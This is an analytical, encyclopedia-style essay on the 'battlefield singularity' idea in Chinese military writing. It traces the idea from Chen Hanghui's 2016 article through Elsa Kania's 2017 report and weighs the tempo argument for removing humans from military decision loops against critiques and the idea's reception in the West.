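# The "battlefield singularity" in Chinese military writing on artificial intelligence

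## Intelligentized warfare and the Chinese article of 2016

The battlefield singularity is a predicted point at which machines set a pace of decisions and combat that human thought can no longer match. *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), by the American analyst Elsa Kania, made the idea known in English. Kania took it from a March 2016 article by the Chinese military writer Chen Hanghui.

Chen was joining a years-long discussion inside the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, about what kind of war would follow the wars of the information age. Much of the vocabulary and several of the examples came from the United States.

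### From informatized to intelligentized war

PLA theorists sort wars by the technology that decides them. *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (Iida, 2020), a Japanese study of how the PLA sees the military impact of AI, illustrates this with a 2013 strategy text from the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's think tank. The text treats matter, energy and information as the three components of war. In mechanized war, armies won by using matter and energy to destroy people and equipment. Informatized warfare (信息化战争) is the PLA's term for present-day war, which depends on networks, sensors and information technology. Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the expected next form, in which AI would be as central as information technology is now. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) describes it as a future battlefield dominated by AI and autonomy.

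"Intelligentized" is an awkward translation of 智能化, and "smart" would also do. Kania chose it because the Academy's journal, *China Military Science*, had used it, and because it keeps the parallel with "informatized".

The PLA cared about the next form of war partly because it had struggled with the last one. It was still mechanizing when information technology changed what a modern army needed, and according to Kania, its thinkers feared another "generational gap" between their forces and the American ones. They also saw a chance that a latecomer might pass the leader while the technology was changing. In March 2017, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission (the body that commands the PLA), spoke of this as 弯道超车, overtaking another car on a bend.

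Chinese writers disagreed about how sharply AI would change warfare. Major General Wang Kebin, who had directed informatization in the former General Staff Department, wrote in 2015 of a single information revolution with three stages: digitalization, networkization and intelligentization. The civilian scholars Jia and Wang (2020) likewise concluded in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* that AI was leading to "informatized warfare based on intelligent units", an improved version of the present form of warfare. Liu, by contrast, expected a profound military revolution. Someone who regards AI as better information technology has less reason than Liu to expect an abrupt change in what commanders do.

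### The decision cycle and the human in it

Chen's prediction is about speed, and military writers usually discuss the speed of decisions in terms of the OODA loop. John Boyd, an American colonel, described combat as a repeated cycle in which each side observes, orients itself by making sense of what it has observed, decides and acts. Each action changes what the other side has to observe, so a force that completes the cycle sooner leaves its opponent responding to a situation that has already passed. Kania found that PLA writers knew the concept and often referred to it. Jia and Wang argue that AI speeds up the "Boyd cycle" and so gives an advantage in informatized combat. One Chinese defense industry expert distinguished "OODA 2.0", in which machines already help to gather and analyze information, from a future "OODA 3.0", in which AI would drive the cycle.

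A person can have one of three positions relative to such a machine. With a human in the loop (人在回路中), a person must approve each action before the machine takes it. With a human on the loop (人在回路上), the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the individual action. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (Zweibelson, 2023) describes a general drift from the first position to the second as AI becomes faster and more capable. Some of that drift predates the current interest in AI, since air defense and ship-borne missile defense were already highly automated. The distinction was not new in China in 2016. Kania traces it to a 2010 paper on drone control from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, and to a September 2016 patent for a system that lets one operator control several drones.

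Boyd's cycle and the three positions together lead to what can be called the tempo argument. Suppose a machine can complete the cycle in two seconds, but an officer needs twenty to read and approve its proposal, so the officer accounts for nearly all of the delay. According to the argument, human approval of each action becomes a military liability if the enemy has removed its own officer from that step.

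### Why the subject took hold in spring 2016

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. According to Kania's *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017), the program combined two kinds of neural network: "value networks", which evaluated positions, and "policy networks", which selected moves. DeepMind had trained them first on the games of human experts and then on games the program played against itself. AlphaGo could only play Go, but it played moves that strong players had not anticipated.

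The PLA usually studies other countries' wars for lessons, but in this case its thinkers studied a game of Go. The ancient Chinese game lends itself to comparison with generalship, and two writers in *PLA Daily*, the PLA's newspaper, later likened the board to the battlefield and the player to the commander. The match also mattered outside the armed forces. An essay from the Hoover Institution suggests that concern over the apparent superiority of Western AI helped prompt the Chinese government's strong support for the technology.

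Within weeks of the match, military scholars held a workshop on it, and the editors of *China Military Science* published a summary dated 2 April 2016. Its title linked Lee's games with AlphaGo to the "intelligentization of military command and decision-making". Participants came from the Academy of Military Science, the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA's main centers of strategic and technical thought. Kania cites the summary for the expected shift to intelligentized warfare and the fear of a generational gap with the United States, but not for the singularity.

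That is perhaps unsurprising, since AlphaGo's victory was poor evidence about speed. Go players take turns under fixed rules, and both see the whole board. The match showed that a machine could judge a complicated position better than a champion, but the tempo argument is about a situation that cannot arise in Go, where one side acts three times while the other is still thinking.

Some in the PLA were already interested in intelligentized warfare before Lee Sedol's match against AlphaGo. Pang Hongliang, a professor at the National Defense University, had been writing about it since the early 2000s. His article on the dawn of an "intelligentization military revolution" appeared in *PLA Daily* on 28 January 2016, about six weeks before the match. Kania cites it as an example of how closely PLA researchers were following the US Department of Defense's Third Offset strategy.

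The Third Offset was an American plan to regain a technological lead through AI, robotics, autonomous control systems, advanced computing and big data. It was called the third because it followed two earlier efforts, the first built around nuclear weapons and the second around precision weapons. In *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy* (2016), US Navy captain Brent Sadler described one of the worries behind the plan, that competitors were reaching parity in precision munitions. The plan gave Chinese readers an official American program to point to when they argued that AI would decide the next military competition. But it was fairly conservative on human control. Its promoters spoke of a "centaur", a human and a machine working as a team, in which the machine's speed would serve human judgment.

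Deep Green was closer to Chen's subject. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran this project in the mid-2000s to build a decision aid for commanders in battle. The software was meant to generate possible courses of action, evaluate them and predict their effects, so that commanders would have options before they needed them. The purpose was to "keep the enemy firmly inside our decision cycle", an application of Boyd's idea. Several PLA authors analyzed the project closely, including Major General Hu Xiaofeng, a war-gaming specialist at the National Defense University, who discussed it at length in a July 2016 lecture. He later co-wrote *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025).

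Hu's lecture came four months after Chen's article, so it cannot have been a source for the article, though both date from the same period of interest in the subject. Deep Green also shows that a military can pursue faster decisions while keeping people in the loop, because the software would do the forecasting and a person would still choose.

### Chen Hanghui's article

"Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game" (人工智能：颠覆性改变“游戏规则”) appeared on China Military Online, the PLA's news website, on 18 March 2016, three days after the last game between Lee and AlphaGo. Chen was affiliated with the Nanjing Army Command College, a school for army officers. This section relies on the one-paragraph account of his article in Kania's report. Kania does not say whether Chen discussed the match.

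In her account, AI and the integration of humans and machines (人机融合) allow ever faster decisions, and operations speed up too as forces try to seize the initiative. At some point, which Chen calls a singularity, the human mind may be unable to keep up. Commanders could then no longer remain directly in the loop. They would keep the ultimate authority to decide but would not take part in each combat decision. Armies would have to reorganize around this arrangement, with intelligent machines as the main fighters and people as planners, administrators and commanders.

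According to Kania, Chen expects the commander to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", but he does not predict war without human command. The sentence about the loops in her report has no note. The sentences on either side cite Chen, and she prints the Chinese for both positions, which suggests that the terms come from a Chinese text, but they may be her way of classifying what he described.

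Other PLA writers also described this division of labor. In the PLA writing up to 2020 that Iida surveyed, unmanned systems do most of the fighting while people withdraw from the front to decide strategy and command campaigns. AI and the human commander are expected to make decisions jointly, each making up for the other's weaknesses. Chen stands out for his explanation that machines take over the individual decisions because people are too slow to make them.

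Kania's paragraph leaves unclear what ultimate authority would mean if events moved too fast for a commander to understand. A commander might set objectives and limits before the fighting starts, or might keep a switch that halts everything. Either could count as being on the loop. But a commander with only the switch would have to know when to use it, which would be difficult if, as predicted, people could no longer follow what was happening.

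Kania gives the Chinese term as 奇点, the ordinary word for a singularity, which Chinese writers use in physics and mathematics as well as for the supposed moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. She does not give 战场奇点, "battlefield singularity". The body of her report refers to a battlefield "singularity" and the summary to a "singularity" on the battlefield, with only the one word in quotation marks each time. This hints that "battlefield" was her description of the setting, but punctuation is weak evidence, and Chen may have used the longer phrase. On the available evidence, "battlefield singularity" is best treated as Kania's English expression for a Chinese writer's use of 奇点, not as an established term of PLA doctrine.

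### How much authority the article has

Chinese military publications differ greatly in how binding they are. A speech by Xi Jinping, who heads both the Party and the Central Military Commission, sets a direction the whole PLA has to follow, but such speeches tend to be general. In the remarks Kania quotes, Xi calls for "strengthening the military through science and technology" and for rapid innovation to close the gap with the United States. He does not say who or what should approve a strike.

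China's 2019 defence white paper, a formal statement of government policy written partly for foreign readers, is cautious about the new form of war. The English version quoted by War on the Rocks describes war as still evolving towards the informatized kind, and intelligent warfare as only "on the horizon". The PLA's strategic guideline tells the forces what kind of war to prepare for. In December 2024, Chai and Hsieh's *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* still treated a change in that guideline, from winning informatized wars to winning intelligentized ones, as something that might happen.

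In August 2016, five months after Chen wrote, the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department published an article in the Party journal *Seeking Truth* on the "tremendous potential" of AI for operational command, planning and decision support. The article showed official interest in using AI at headquarters in a supporting role.

The Academy of Military Science ranks high among research bodies because it directly supports the Commission and formulates strategy and doctrine, so its books carry more weight than most. The National Defense University educates officers, and its textbooks show what the PLA wants them to learn. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) regards the university's 2020 strategy textbook as a decisive turn because it made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. An article in the Academy's journal has less standing than either kind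 of book, but it shows which arguments the PLA's leading scholars consider worth having. The AlphaGo summary is useful in this way because it records a discussion across three institutions.

A very large body of signed commentary in newspapers and on military websites ranks below these sources. In 2017, it appeared to Kania that the PLA had no formal, official AI strategy that readers could check such pieces against. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, still found it difficult to form a full picture of how far the Chinese and American militaries had come in developing and adopting AI. A piece can be more valuable because of the post its author holds. Liu Guozhi, for example, headed a commission that helps to direct military research when he said that human-machine hybrid intelligence would be the highest form of future intelligence.

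Kania does not mention Chen holding a comparable post. His article is good evidence that a writer at a PLA college could publish this prediction on a PLA website in 2016. It is weak evidence of what the PLA as an institution believed, and no evidence of what it had decided. Kania later wrote that she did not consider the article official or entirely authoritative.

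## Elsa Kania's 2017 report and the argument about speed

Kania wrote of a battlefield "singularity" nine months before she published the report named after it. The phrase appears in *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), her written testimony of 23 February 2017 to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. She returned to the idea in an article in June and in the report in November. She drew on the same Chinese article each time, but she changed her account of who held the view, how certain it was and what it meant for human control.

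### The phrase in three texts

The testimony is largely about drones. The singularity comes up in a passage on command systems, where Kania writes that the demand for "cognitive speed" could eventually lead to a point where operational command requires faster reactions than people are capable of. She presents this as her own projection, and only a footnote shows that she was drawing on Chen Hanghui. She adds that AI could then act as a "computer joint staff" (电脑参谋), citing Yuan Yi, a researcher at the Academy of Military Science. She does not discuss what the human commander would still have to approve.

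In an article for the online journal The Strategy Bridge on 8 June, Kania attributed the expectation to "certain PLA thinkers", but her note again cites only Chen. She added her own conclusion that there "may be a point" at which a human in the loop becomes a liability.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published the report on 28 November. Kania kept the phrase "certain PLA thinkers" and added the passage in which commanders move from being in the loop to being on the loop. She also qualified some of her claims. In June she had wondered whether the American reliance on human intuition might be infeasible for future warfare at machine speed, but in November she limited the question to "aspects of" future warfare.

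In June, Kania had written only that relying on a human in the loop "may" at some stage turn into a handicap. She now wrote that there "inevitably will" be contexts in which it does, although she qualified the claim by referring to keeping a human "fully" in the loop. "Inevitably" is easy to defend for the automated air and missile defenses she mentions soon afterwards, but harder to defend for a headquarters planning a campaign, where she had placed the singularity in February.

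### What the report covers and what open sources can show

Despite its title, the report discusses the singularity in about two paragraphs of the body and briefly again in a comparison with the United States. Kania gives far more space to China's national plans for AI, "military-civil fusion" (the policy of moving technology between civilian companies and the armed forces), and the uses the PLA had in mind. These included unmanned weapons, intelligence analysis, cyber and electronic warfare, war-gaming, and support for commanders. The report ends with recommendations for the Pentagon.

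Kania worked from publicly available Chinese-language material, such as press reports, government plans, academic articles, technical journals and patents. She had also talked with PLA academics. The published material is good evidence of what people in the PLA were writing about and what institutions were funding or wanted to advertise. For example, a state-owned electronics company announced in June 2017 that it had flown a swarm of 119 fixed-wing drones. In September, an AI system called CASIA-Prophet 1.0 beat human teams seven to one in a national war-gaming final.

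Such material reveals much less about how well a system works. Liu Zhong, an engineer at the National University of Defense Technology, had led work since 2006 on a command system that the Chinese press praised as an "external brain" for commanders. Kania wrote in her February testimony that units had reportedly received it formally. In November she wrote more cautiously that some units had it "on at least an experimental basis". She had no detailed information about what the system did, so she could not tell whether it had made any commander's decisions faster. She acknowledged such limits, calling her analysis "necessarily somewhat speculative" and warning that some research had probably left no public trace.

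Later researchers had the same difficulty. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, still found the sophistication of Chinese systems hard to evaluate. Bresnick noted in 2024 that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and kept its definitions deliberately vague, although Chinese strategists and academics had published thousands of commentaries, reports and articles. According to Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, nobody could accurately measure how far the PLA had integrated AI into its forces.

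### One article behind "certain PLA thinkers"

Kania attributes the idea of the singularity to "certain PLA thinkers." Open sources should be able to support a claim about what people wrote, but her support is thin. She names only one such thinker, and her one note on the idea in the summary and three notes on the main passage in the body all cite Chen's article.

In the same part of the report, Kania says that the need for cognitive speed could lead the PLA to rely more on AI for decisions, and cites a July 2016 article by Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya on the challenges to military command. It appeared in *China Military Science*, a weightier publication than Chen's. The article suggests that Chen was not alone in caring about speed, but an officer may want faster decisions without believing that people will have to stop making them. Kania does not cite the article for the idea that people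 will reach a point where they can no longer keep up.

In a 2021 note, Kania wrote that Chen's article was not official or entirely authoritative, and added that similar sentiments recurred in reasonably authoritative writings. The first remark would have been useful in 2017, when she gave Chen's name and college in her endnotes but did not say how much weight his article deserved. The claim about other writings has to be judged on those texts, and it does not broaden the range of sources she cited in 2017.

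### In, on or out of the loop

In the summary, Kania writes that the PLA recognizes the importance of people and machines working together and is probably concerned about controllability. But she thinks it could be less averse than the United States to taking humans "out of the loop" to gain an advantage.

In the body of the report, however, the passage based on Chen describes commanders moving onto the loop, not out of it. Two pages later, Kania writes of recognition within the PLA that future warfare could require taking humans out of the loop. In a footnote, she cautions that a consensus on the issue was unlikely, though she found it noteworthy that PLA thinkers discussed the possibility openly. She also thought the PLA was unlikely to move imminently to full autonomy.

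One of her reasons was the PLA's habit of centralizing command. Senior officers often distrust their subordinates and use information technology to bypass them, a practice known as "skip-echelon command" (越级指挥). In June, Kania argued that this culture could lead the PLA to rely more on AI and less on human judgment.

By November, Kania saw that the same reluctance to delegate to junior officers could instead make commanders unwilling to delegate to software, especially for weapons that the leadership keeps under its direct control, such as nuclear missiles. The PLA also answers to the Party, which has reasons to worry about machines it cannot control. Kania mentions two chatbots that the Chinese company Tencent shut down after they called the Party "corrupt and incompetent".

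Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, was more confident, predicting that authoritarian regimes would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" because they regard people as the weakness in the machine. Kania quotes him but concludes that it was too early to say. Her evidence supports that conclusion better than it supports the sentence in her summary. She found some openness to removing people, strong institutional reasons for keeping them, and no decision by the PLA either way.

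### The tempo argument, premise by premise

Even if only one Chinese writer had predicted the singularity, he could still be right. Kania does not set out the reasoning in steps, but the tempo argument needs something like the following premises:

1. AI shortens the parts of the decision cycle that machines can perform.
2. People cannot speed up their approval to match, so approval takes up a growing share of the time that remains.
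3. Completing the cycle sooner changes the outcome of the fight.
4. An opponent will stop waiting for human approval, or will use weapons that leave no time for it.
5. A force gains more from the extra speed than it loses through mistakes that a person would have caught.

It is easy to accept that machines are getting faster and that people need a minimum amount of time to read and think. Whether the time saved matters depends on the operation. The two cases below are hypothetical and use assumed numbers.

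Suppose a ship detects a missile 30 km away, approaching at 300 metres per second. The missile will arrive in 100 seconds. The ship's machines can handle many targets at once, but they need 30 seconds for everything except approval, including the flight of the interceptor. That leaves 70 seconds for approval. An officer needs 15 seconds to check and approve each target, so there is time to approve four. If twelve missiles arrive together, the officer runs out of time before approving the other eight.

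In general, if *d* is the detection distance, *v* the missile's speed, *m* the machines' time and *h* the time for one approval, the officer can approve (*d*/*v* − *m*)/*h* targets, rounded down. Faster missiles quickly reduce that number to zero:

| Missile speed | Time until arrival | Time left for approval | Targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 100 s | 70 s | 4 |
| 600 m/s | 50 s | 20 s | 1 |
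| 900 m/s | 33 s | 3 s | 0 |

If a person had to approve every shot, the ship would never fire at a missile travelling at 900 metres per second. This is the most convincing form of the tempo argument. The missile's speed is enough to support it, even if the opponent has not automated its own decisions.

The ship's crew would have other options, though. Against missiles flying at 300 metres per second, three officers could divide the twelve targets between them, or one officer could approve the defense against the whole raid in a single decision. If a sensor detected the raid at 63 km, one officer would have time to approve all twelve engagements separately. If the machines needed 10 seconds instead of 30, the officer could approve engagements against six of the slower missiles, or one of the fastest. Faster machines can therefore give a person more time, provided that nobody uses the time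 saved for something else.

A fleet might need 48 hours to sail to its position after its staff has spent an hour choosing the destination. If AI cuts that hour to a minute, the fleet arrives 59 minutes sooner, which saves about 2% of the 49 hours. The staff could keep its hour of discussion with very little delay, and a poor choice of destination might waste the two days of sailing.

Chen's prediction is about commanders, and Kania found that PLA researchers were especially interested in using AI to support command decisions. But the case for removing humans from decisions is strongest in close-range missile defense, much of which navies and air defense forces had automated before Chen wrote. A singularity for commanders would require headquarters to have as little time to decide as a ship's crew facing an incoming missile.

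### Whether decisions are the slow part

Much of war consists of moving ships, troops and ammunition, and faster decisions do not shorten these journeys. An army that spends most of its time waiting for fuel would gain little by removing its officers from the decision cycle.

A defender of the tempo argument can answer that the voyage is a misleading example because the destination stays still. If a mobile missile launcher stays in one place for 40 minutes, a staff that needs an hour to order a strike will always be too late, while one that needs a minute will leave 39 minutes for the strike itself. Other operations involve almost no travel time, and Kania singles out cyber operations as an area where AI could be critical to rapid command.

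This is a good reply, but it is a better argument for faster staff work than for removing the person. Once software has prepared the strike in a minute, an officer could spend five more minutes checking it and still leave 34 for the attack. Human approval becomes a liability only when it takes a long time relative to the time available. That has to be worked out for each kind of operation and can't be inferred from an increase in the general pace of war.

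### Prediction and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) raise a deeper objection in *Prediction and Judgment*, arguing that AI is not a simple substitute for human decision-making and that relying on it will make people more important in war. Georgia Tech's summary of their work divides a decision into four parts: data about the situation, a prediction based on the data, a judgment about the best way to act given one's goals and values, and the action itself. As machine learning makes prediction easier, the good data and clear judgment that must accompany it become more valuable.

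The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* gives an everyday example. An AI may predict whether it will rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella. On the ship, the machine might calculate a 95% chance that an approaching aircraft is hostile. However fast it does so, someone still has to decide whether to accept a 5% chance of shooting down an airliner.

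Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that companies' success with AI does not automatically carry over to the battlefield, because good data and clear judgment may be missing in war. They expect uncertainty, friction inside organizations and constant controversy. Kania reports that PLA researchers had noticed part of this problem, the difficulty of obtaining suitable data for training command systems. A military has trouble assembling complete data even about its own forces, and more trouble getting it about an enemy.

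But people can exercise judgment in advance. Before the raid, a captain could order the system to fire at anything that flies faster than a certain speed, comes from a certain direction and does not answer a radio call. The captain's values would then govern every shot, even though nobody approved each one. Kania attributes a similar arrangement to Chen. If this works, human judgment can matter more, as Goldfarb and Lindsay argue, while moving out of the individual decision, as Chen argues.

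Judging in advance works only as far as the captain can foresee the situation. An enemy who learns the rule can send decoys that trigger it or missiles that evade it, and an airliner with a broken radio would meet every condition. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2020) opens with a passage from Clausewitz about commanders who must rely on their own talent, which "operate[s] outside the rules". Advance judgment is most reliable in a narrow task, such as defending a ship on the open sea, and becomes least reliable in the complicated decisions of a campaign. So this objection, too, is stronger against a singularity for commanders than against automated missile defense.

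### Mistakes and the pressure to compete

The tempo argument also depends on the benefits of speed outweighing the mistakes that come with it. Kania points out that AI often makes unpredictable errors that no human would make. She warns that the pressure to outpace an enemy's decisions could lead to "momentum-driven escalation", in which a crisis grows because each side's systems react to the other's before anyone can stop them. If both sides become equally fast, neither gains a lead, and both have less time to catch errors such as a false radar track.

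But each side may still fear being the only one to slow down. A military that would prefer to keep its officers in the loop may remove them because it expects its rival to do so, even if that expectation is mistaken. Evidence about what the PLA intends therefore matters to the argument, and a summary that overstates the PLA's willingness to remove people could add to the pressure on its rivals to remove their own officers.

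In her testimony, Kania gave a reason for autonomy other than speed. An enemy can jam or hack the satellite links through which operators control drones, and she thought this might lead the PLA to move towards autonomy more rapidly. A drone that has lost contact with its operator needs to act alone even if it has an hour to decide. Greater autonomy in Chinese weapons would therefore not by itself confirm that speed was the reason.

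A military can also keep a person formally in the loop while giving that person very little to do. Kania asks whether someone who approves a target is really in the loop if machine learning has processed most of the intelligence behind the choice. Similarly, in the missile example, an officer with three seconds left could still press a button and satisfy the rule requiring human approval, but would have no time to check anything. The number of approvals is therefore little evidence of control unless one also knows how long each took and how often the officer refused.

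## How Western readers used the idea after 2017

Most people who heard of the battlefield singularity heard of it from writers who had read Kania's report or read about it. These writers usually repeated her statement that some PLA thinkers expected such a point, but they often left out her doubts, and several changed what the singularity was or who had predicted it.

### The press in late 2017

Reuters covered Kania's report on the day it came out. Stewart's *China racing for AI military edge over U.S* (2017) opens with a facial-recognition contest won by a Chinese start-up and reaches the singularity only in the second half. Pakistan's Express Tribune printed the story, credited to Reuters, as *Artificial intelligence dictating the pace as China races for military edge* (2017). Stewart kept much of Kania's caution, attributing the idea to "some PLA thinkers" and telling readers that she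 considered much of her research speculative. He added that it was unclear whether the PLA would require a human role in attacks by machines, as Pentagon policy then did. But he left out the part of the idea in which the commander moves onto the loop and keeps ultimate authority, so his readers were told that people would fall behind but not what role they would keep.

Two days later, TNW's *China inches toward AI supremacy as US continues to ignore science* (2017) quoted Kania's sentence about "certain PLA thinkers" in full but left out the next one, about the loop. The writer found it "terrifying" to imagine a world where the best machines decide military supremacy, and credited "the analysis" with an estimate that the American lead would last another five years. In Stewart's story, that estimate came from Eric Schmidt, chairman of Google's parent company, speaking at a conference.

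The defense trade publisher Shephard Media made the most extreme claim. Its *China's AI revolution threatens US* opened by describing an AI superpower that "could effectively destroy the American military by 2030". Kania's claim, as Stewart quoted it, was that China "may have the capability to overtake the United States in AI". The Chinese government had aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, so Shephard's writer may have taken the date from that goal and applied it to a military defeat.

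### "Humans Are Obsolete"

The National Interest's *China's Scary Vision of Future Warfare* has the words "Humans Are Obsolete" in its headline, but its author, Michael Peck, softens this to "almost obsolete" in his first sentence. He mainly discusses a Chinese article published in several government journals, excerpts of which the US Army's Foreign Military Studies Office had translated. The article predicts that human fighters will leave the front line and that machines will fight people or other machines. It also predicts that implants, external skeletons and brain-machine interfaces will create "superman combatants", which is hard to reconcile with the headline's claim that humans are obsolete.

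Peck introduces the singularity near the end, quoting a 2017 passage in which Kania wrote that keeping humans in the loop could become a liability. He does not mention that she was relying on Chen. The result looks like a single Chinese vision in which people disappear from both the fighting and the decisions. The excerpts Peck quotes are mostly about who will fight, so they are poor evidence that humans will stop making the decisions. An army could withdraw every soldier from the front and still have an officer approve each shot from a distance, as the operators of remotely piloted drones do.

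### A missing qualification

Kania wrote in a summary sentence that the PLA might be willing to take humans out of the loop, but that it was probably also concerned about controllability. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute quoted the sentence in full. In *AI Singularity and the Growing Risk of Surprise* (2020), the Israeli brigadier general Meir Finkel quoted the part about willingness but left out the concern. His article appeared in *PRISM*, a journal of the US National Defense University, so American officers read the claim there without its qualification.

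Finkel also changed the meaning of "singularity." Chen was describing a battlefield that had become too fast for its commanders. Finkel begins with the futurists' meaning, computers surpassing human intelligence, and then treats the singularity as something a military could acquire. He writes that "we should seek to achieve and employ it" while denying adversaries the chance to do so. Such a capability gives militaries a reason to race, whereas a condition that would overwhelm commanders on both sides might give them a shared reason to avoid it.

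Finkel's practical advice is about people, and his examples come from the Israel Defense Forces. The IDF runs exercises in which the mission changes at the outset, tests cadets on how well they recognize a change in the enemy's behavior, and operates a wartime center that sends lessons back to units within 24 hours. Finkel acknowledges that these practices were not meant for an AI singularity. They could help an army recover from a surprise during a war, but lessons that arrive the next day can't help an officer who has three seconds to approve a shot.

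### Hyperwar

A very similar American idea appeared four months before Kania's report. In July 2017, John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, head of the AI company SparkCognition, published "On Hyperwar" in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute. The word "hyperwar" dates to the Second World War, when it referred to fighting in many theaters at once. In an extract from their later book, Husain and Allen redefine it as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, which they say cuts the time needed for a cycle to almost nothing.

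In Chen's account, combat speeds up until people have to hand over decisions to machines, whereas the two Americans define hyperwar as combat that is fast because people have already handed them over. The difference matters because a military that follows the American definition is choosing the speed, and could choose to fight more slowly.

Husain and Allen give other reasons for automating decisions. Software does not tire and fall back on instinct as people do, and a military can copy it onto cheap hardware as often as it likes. They also expect machines to coordinate better. A program could gather many small drones where the enemy is weak, strike with them, and scatter them before reinforcements arrive, so a small force might defeat a larger one piece by piece.

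"On Hyperwar" also answers the objection that supplies, rather than decisions, slow armies down. It argues that robots need energy and ammunition but no food, clothing or medical evacuation. That would make the supply line smaller, but it would not shorten the journey to the front. The argument also overlooks repairs, which is surprising because co-author Amir Husain's company made software to predict when machines would fail.

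Husain was more guarded in an interview for C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017). He expected AI to make it almost impossible to keep humans in the loop "in most places". But he thought commanders could still supply the intent, people would decide whether to start a war, and a person might still have to pull the trigger for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflict. This division of labor is close to the one Kania found in Chen's writing.

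The definition of hyperwar later became looser. According to a summary by INSS, a research institute at the National Defense University, Allen told a Defense Department audience in December 2021 that hyperwar was the acceleration of conflict through advancing technology, a definition that would also fit much of earlier military history.

### Scharre and the loss of control

Paul Scharre, who wrote the preface to Kania's report, discussed Chen and hyperwar together in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from the book, he attributes the idea of a battlefield singularity to "some Chinese military scholars" and, like Kania, names only Chen, but he also quotes Chen. In the translation he uses, combat gets faster until it reaches a "singularity" and the human brain "must give up most of the decision-making power to highly intelligent machines".

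Chen sounds more certain here than in Kania's paraphrase, in which the human mind may be unable to keep up. He also says "most" of the power, which leaves some to people. He puts only "singularity" in quotation marks and mentions the battlefield separately, which supports the view that "battlefield singularity" was Kania's phrase.

Scharre also attributes the loss of control to the number of drones, not only to speed. Because human attention is limited, a military unit usually consists of three to five smaller ones. If every commander directs four subordinates, an order needs five levels of command to reach 1,024 drones (4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4). An AI system could coordinate all the drones directly, and the levels in between would only hinder it. Extra officers would help less here than in a ship's missile defense, because each drone's best move depends on what the others are doing. A person could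 set the swarm's goals, supervise it and perhaps intervene. Scharre calls this arrangement the "shepherd model", a term he takes from the chess champion Garry Kasparov.

He also worries about a larger danger than Chen's overwhelmed commander, which is that people might start a war and then be unable to control its escalation or end it when they wanted. Accidents could also cause widespread devastation before anyone could intervene. Suppose a false radar track causes one automated system to fire on another, and the two then take turns returning fire, with one shot every two seconds. If an officer takes a minute to work out what is happening, the systems will have fired about 30 times by then. Every shot after the first was a response to a real attack, as the designers intended, so making the systems more accurate at recognizing attacks would not stop the exchange once it had begun.

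Scharre considered such a loss of control unlikely in the near or even medium term, and thought battlefield-wide swarming was probably decades away, if it came at all. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, but his estimate also depended on how soon armies would reorganize around it.

### Whether the idea is distinctively Chinese

Chen wrote 16 months before "On Hyperwar" appeared, so he cannot have taken the idea from that article, and there is no sign that the article took it from him. C4ISRNET traces the collaboration behind the article to conversations a few years earlier, which grew partly out of Husain's work on autonomous cybersecurity. Both Chen and "On Hyperwar" draw on Boyd's cycle. Anyone who believes that the faster side wins, and that machines are faster than people, is likely to reach a similar prediction. CNAS's *Getting to grips with military robotics* also includes such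 a prediction, without a Chinese source, alongside the American theorist Frank Hoffman's view that human will, fear and genius may become less evident in war.

*Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that faith in unmanned warfare is a Western cultural bias, and that Western nations are too invested in the belief that machines will matter more than masses of people. Kania never presented PLA thinking as isolated from American debates, and a week after her report she repeated the point in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Power* (2017).

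The PLA's response to the prediction could be distinctively Chinese, even though the prediction itself is not. Kania thought the PLA's strategic culture and organization might lead it away from the American approach. In CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024), her colleague Jacob Stokes testified that none of the PLA's lethal weapons appeared to have meaningful AI-enabled autonomy. He added that Chinese leaders insisted on tight political control, particularly of nuclear weapons. His testimony gives little support to the fear that the PLA was already taking people out of the loop, though he also stressed how secretive China was about its military AI.

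### Two conclusions for policy

Allen and Husain concluded that the United States had to move faster. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *AI Will Change the Balance of Power*, they called on it to "stay nimble and ramp up investments" in learning, research and development. Husain gave the best argument for this to C4ISRNET. Much of America's advantage comes from its people, whom it can afford to train better than anyone else. If a poorer rival could develop one skilled autonomous pilot in simulation and copy it, that advantage would shrink, perhaps quickly, and a country that had waited would have little time to respond. The argument could still be right even though Husain had a commercial interest in its conclusion.

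Investing more in AI does not require accepting less human control. TNW listed recommendations from Kania's report to limit illicit technology transfers, fund research and attract talent, and the Pentagon could follow all of them while keeping every officer in the loop. Husain himself wanted a balance. He said that too little human control too soon would compromise safety, while too much would leave American forces at the mercy of "tight enemy OODA loops". Outside close-range missile defense, how much weight his warning about too much control deserves depends on how much the enemy has actually automated, and Stokes's testimony suggests that China had not automated much in 2024.

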